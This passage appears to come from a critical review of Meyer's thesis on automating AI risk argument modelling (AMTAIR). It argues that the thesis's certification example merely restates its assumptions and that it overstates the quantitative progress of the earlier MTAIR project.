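This result mostly restates the assumption about how well certification works. If catastrophe requires somebody to deploy a misaligned system, the risk falls in proportion to the chance of deployment, so cutting that chance from 70% to 17% lowers the risk from 5% to 1.2%. If certification only cut it to 50%, the risk would be 3.6%. Automation doesn't help decide which of these is right, because texts that argue AI is dangerous usually don't cover how well a particular law would work.

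The example also includes no cost, and it doesn't specify who would run the certification scheme or what developers would do with systems that failed. Meyer describes how the system "might" evaluate the rule and what an "ideal implementation" would support. The thesis demonstrated the extraction of arguments, but its policy evaluation was an illustration.

Other project documents support this reading. The *Research Proposal*, which names Meyer and Coleman Snell as the core team, asked for about $200,000 over 12 months. It scheduled a module for evaluating policies in the seventh and eighth months and left a policy simulator with cost-benefit analysis outside the initial scope. The thesis's *Discussion* chapter treats adversarial testing and empirical validation as work still to do. An appendix, *From Prototype to Platform*, lists an interface for testing interventions as a future development.

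### Two accounts of MTAIR

The thesis overstates MTAIR's progress. Its background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, says the team gathered probabilities through structured interviews with experts and used sensitivity analysis to find which questions mattered most. The *Research Proposal* says MTAIR had a Bayesian network that quantified uncertainty.

According to MTAIR's own publications, the quantitative model was still largely a plan in 2021. The team had tried its elicitation methods only on itself, and Manheim had rejected the label "Bayesian network". The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* says only that the software "can incorporate" probability estimates.

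A likely cause of the confusion is that the thesis conflates the 2021 map with the 2023 model. It reproduces a diagram of Carlsmith's six steps, the outside views and the weights, and dates it to July 2021, but the diagram matches the 2023 model, which contains reviewers' estimates from August 2022. Anyone who took the diagram for part of the original map would conclude that the map had numbers in it.

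The mistake affects the case for automation. Meyer estimates that formalising one argument by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, and concludes that labour was the constraint on MTAIR. But 400 hours is only about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Automation could save that time, but the 2021 map was already drawn, and drawing diagrams faster wouldn't have supplied the options, costs and estimates of each option's effects that it lacked for policy analysis.

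Neither MTAIR nor AMTAIR appears to have published anything in 2026. Other groups have continued to quantify AI risk, apparently without building on either project. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which introduces SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, is inspired by a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and describes the work as "a first attempt at AI risk quantification".
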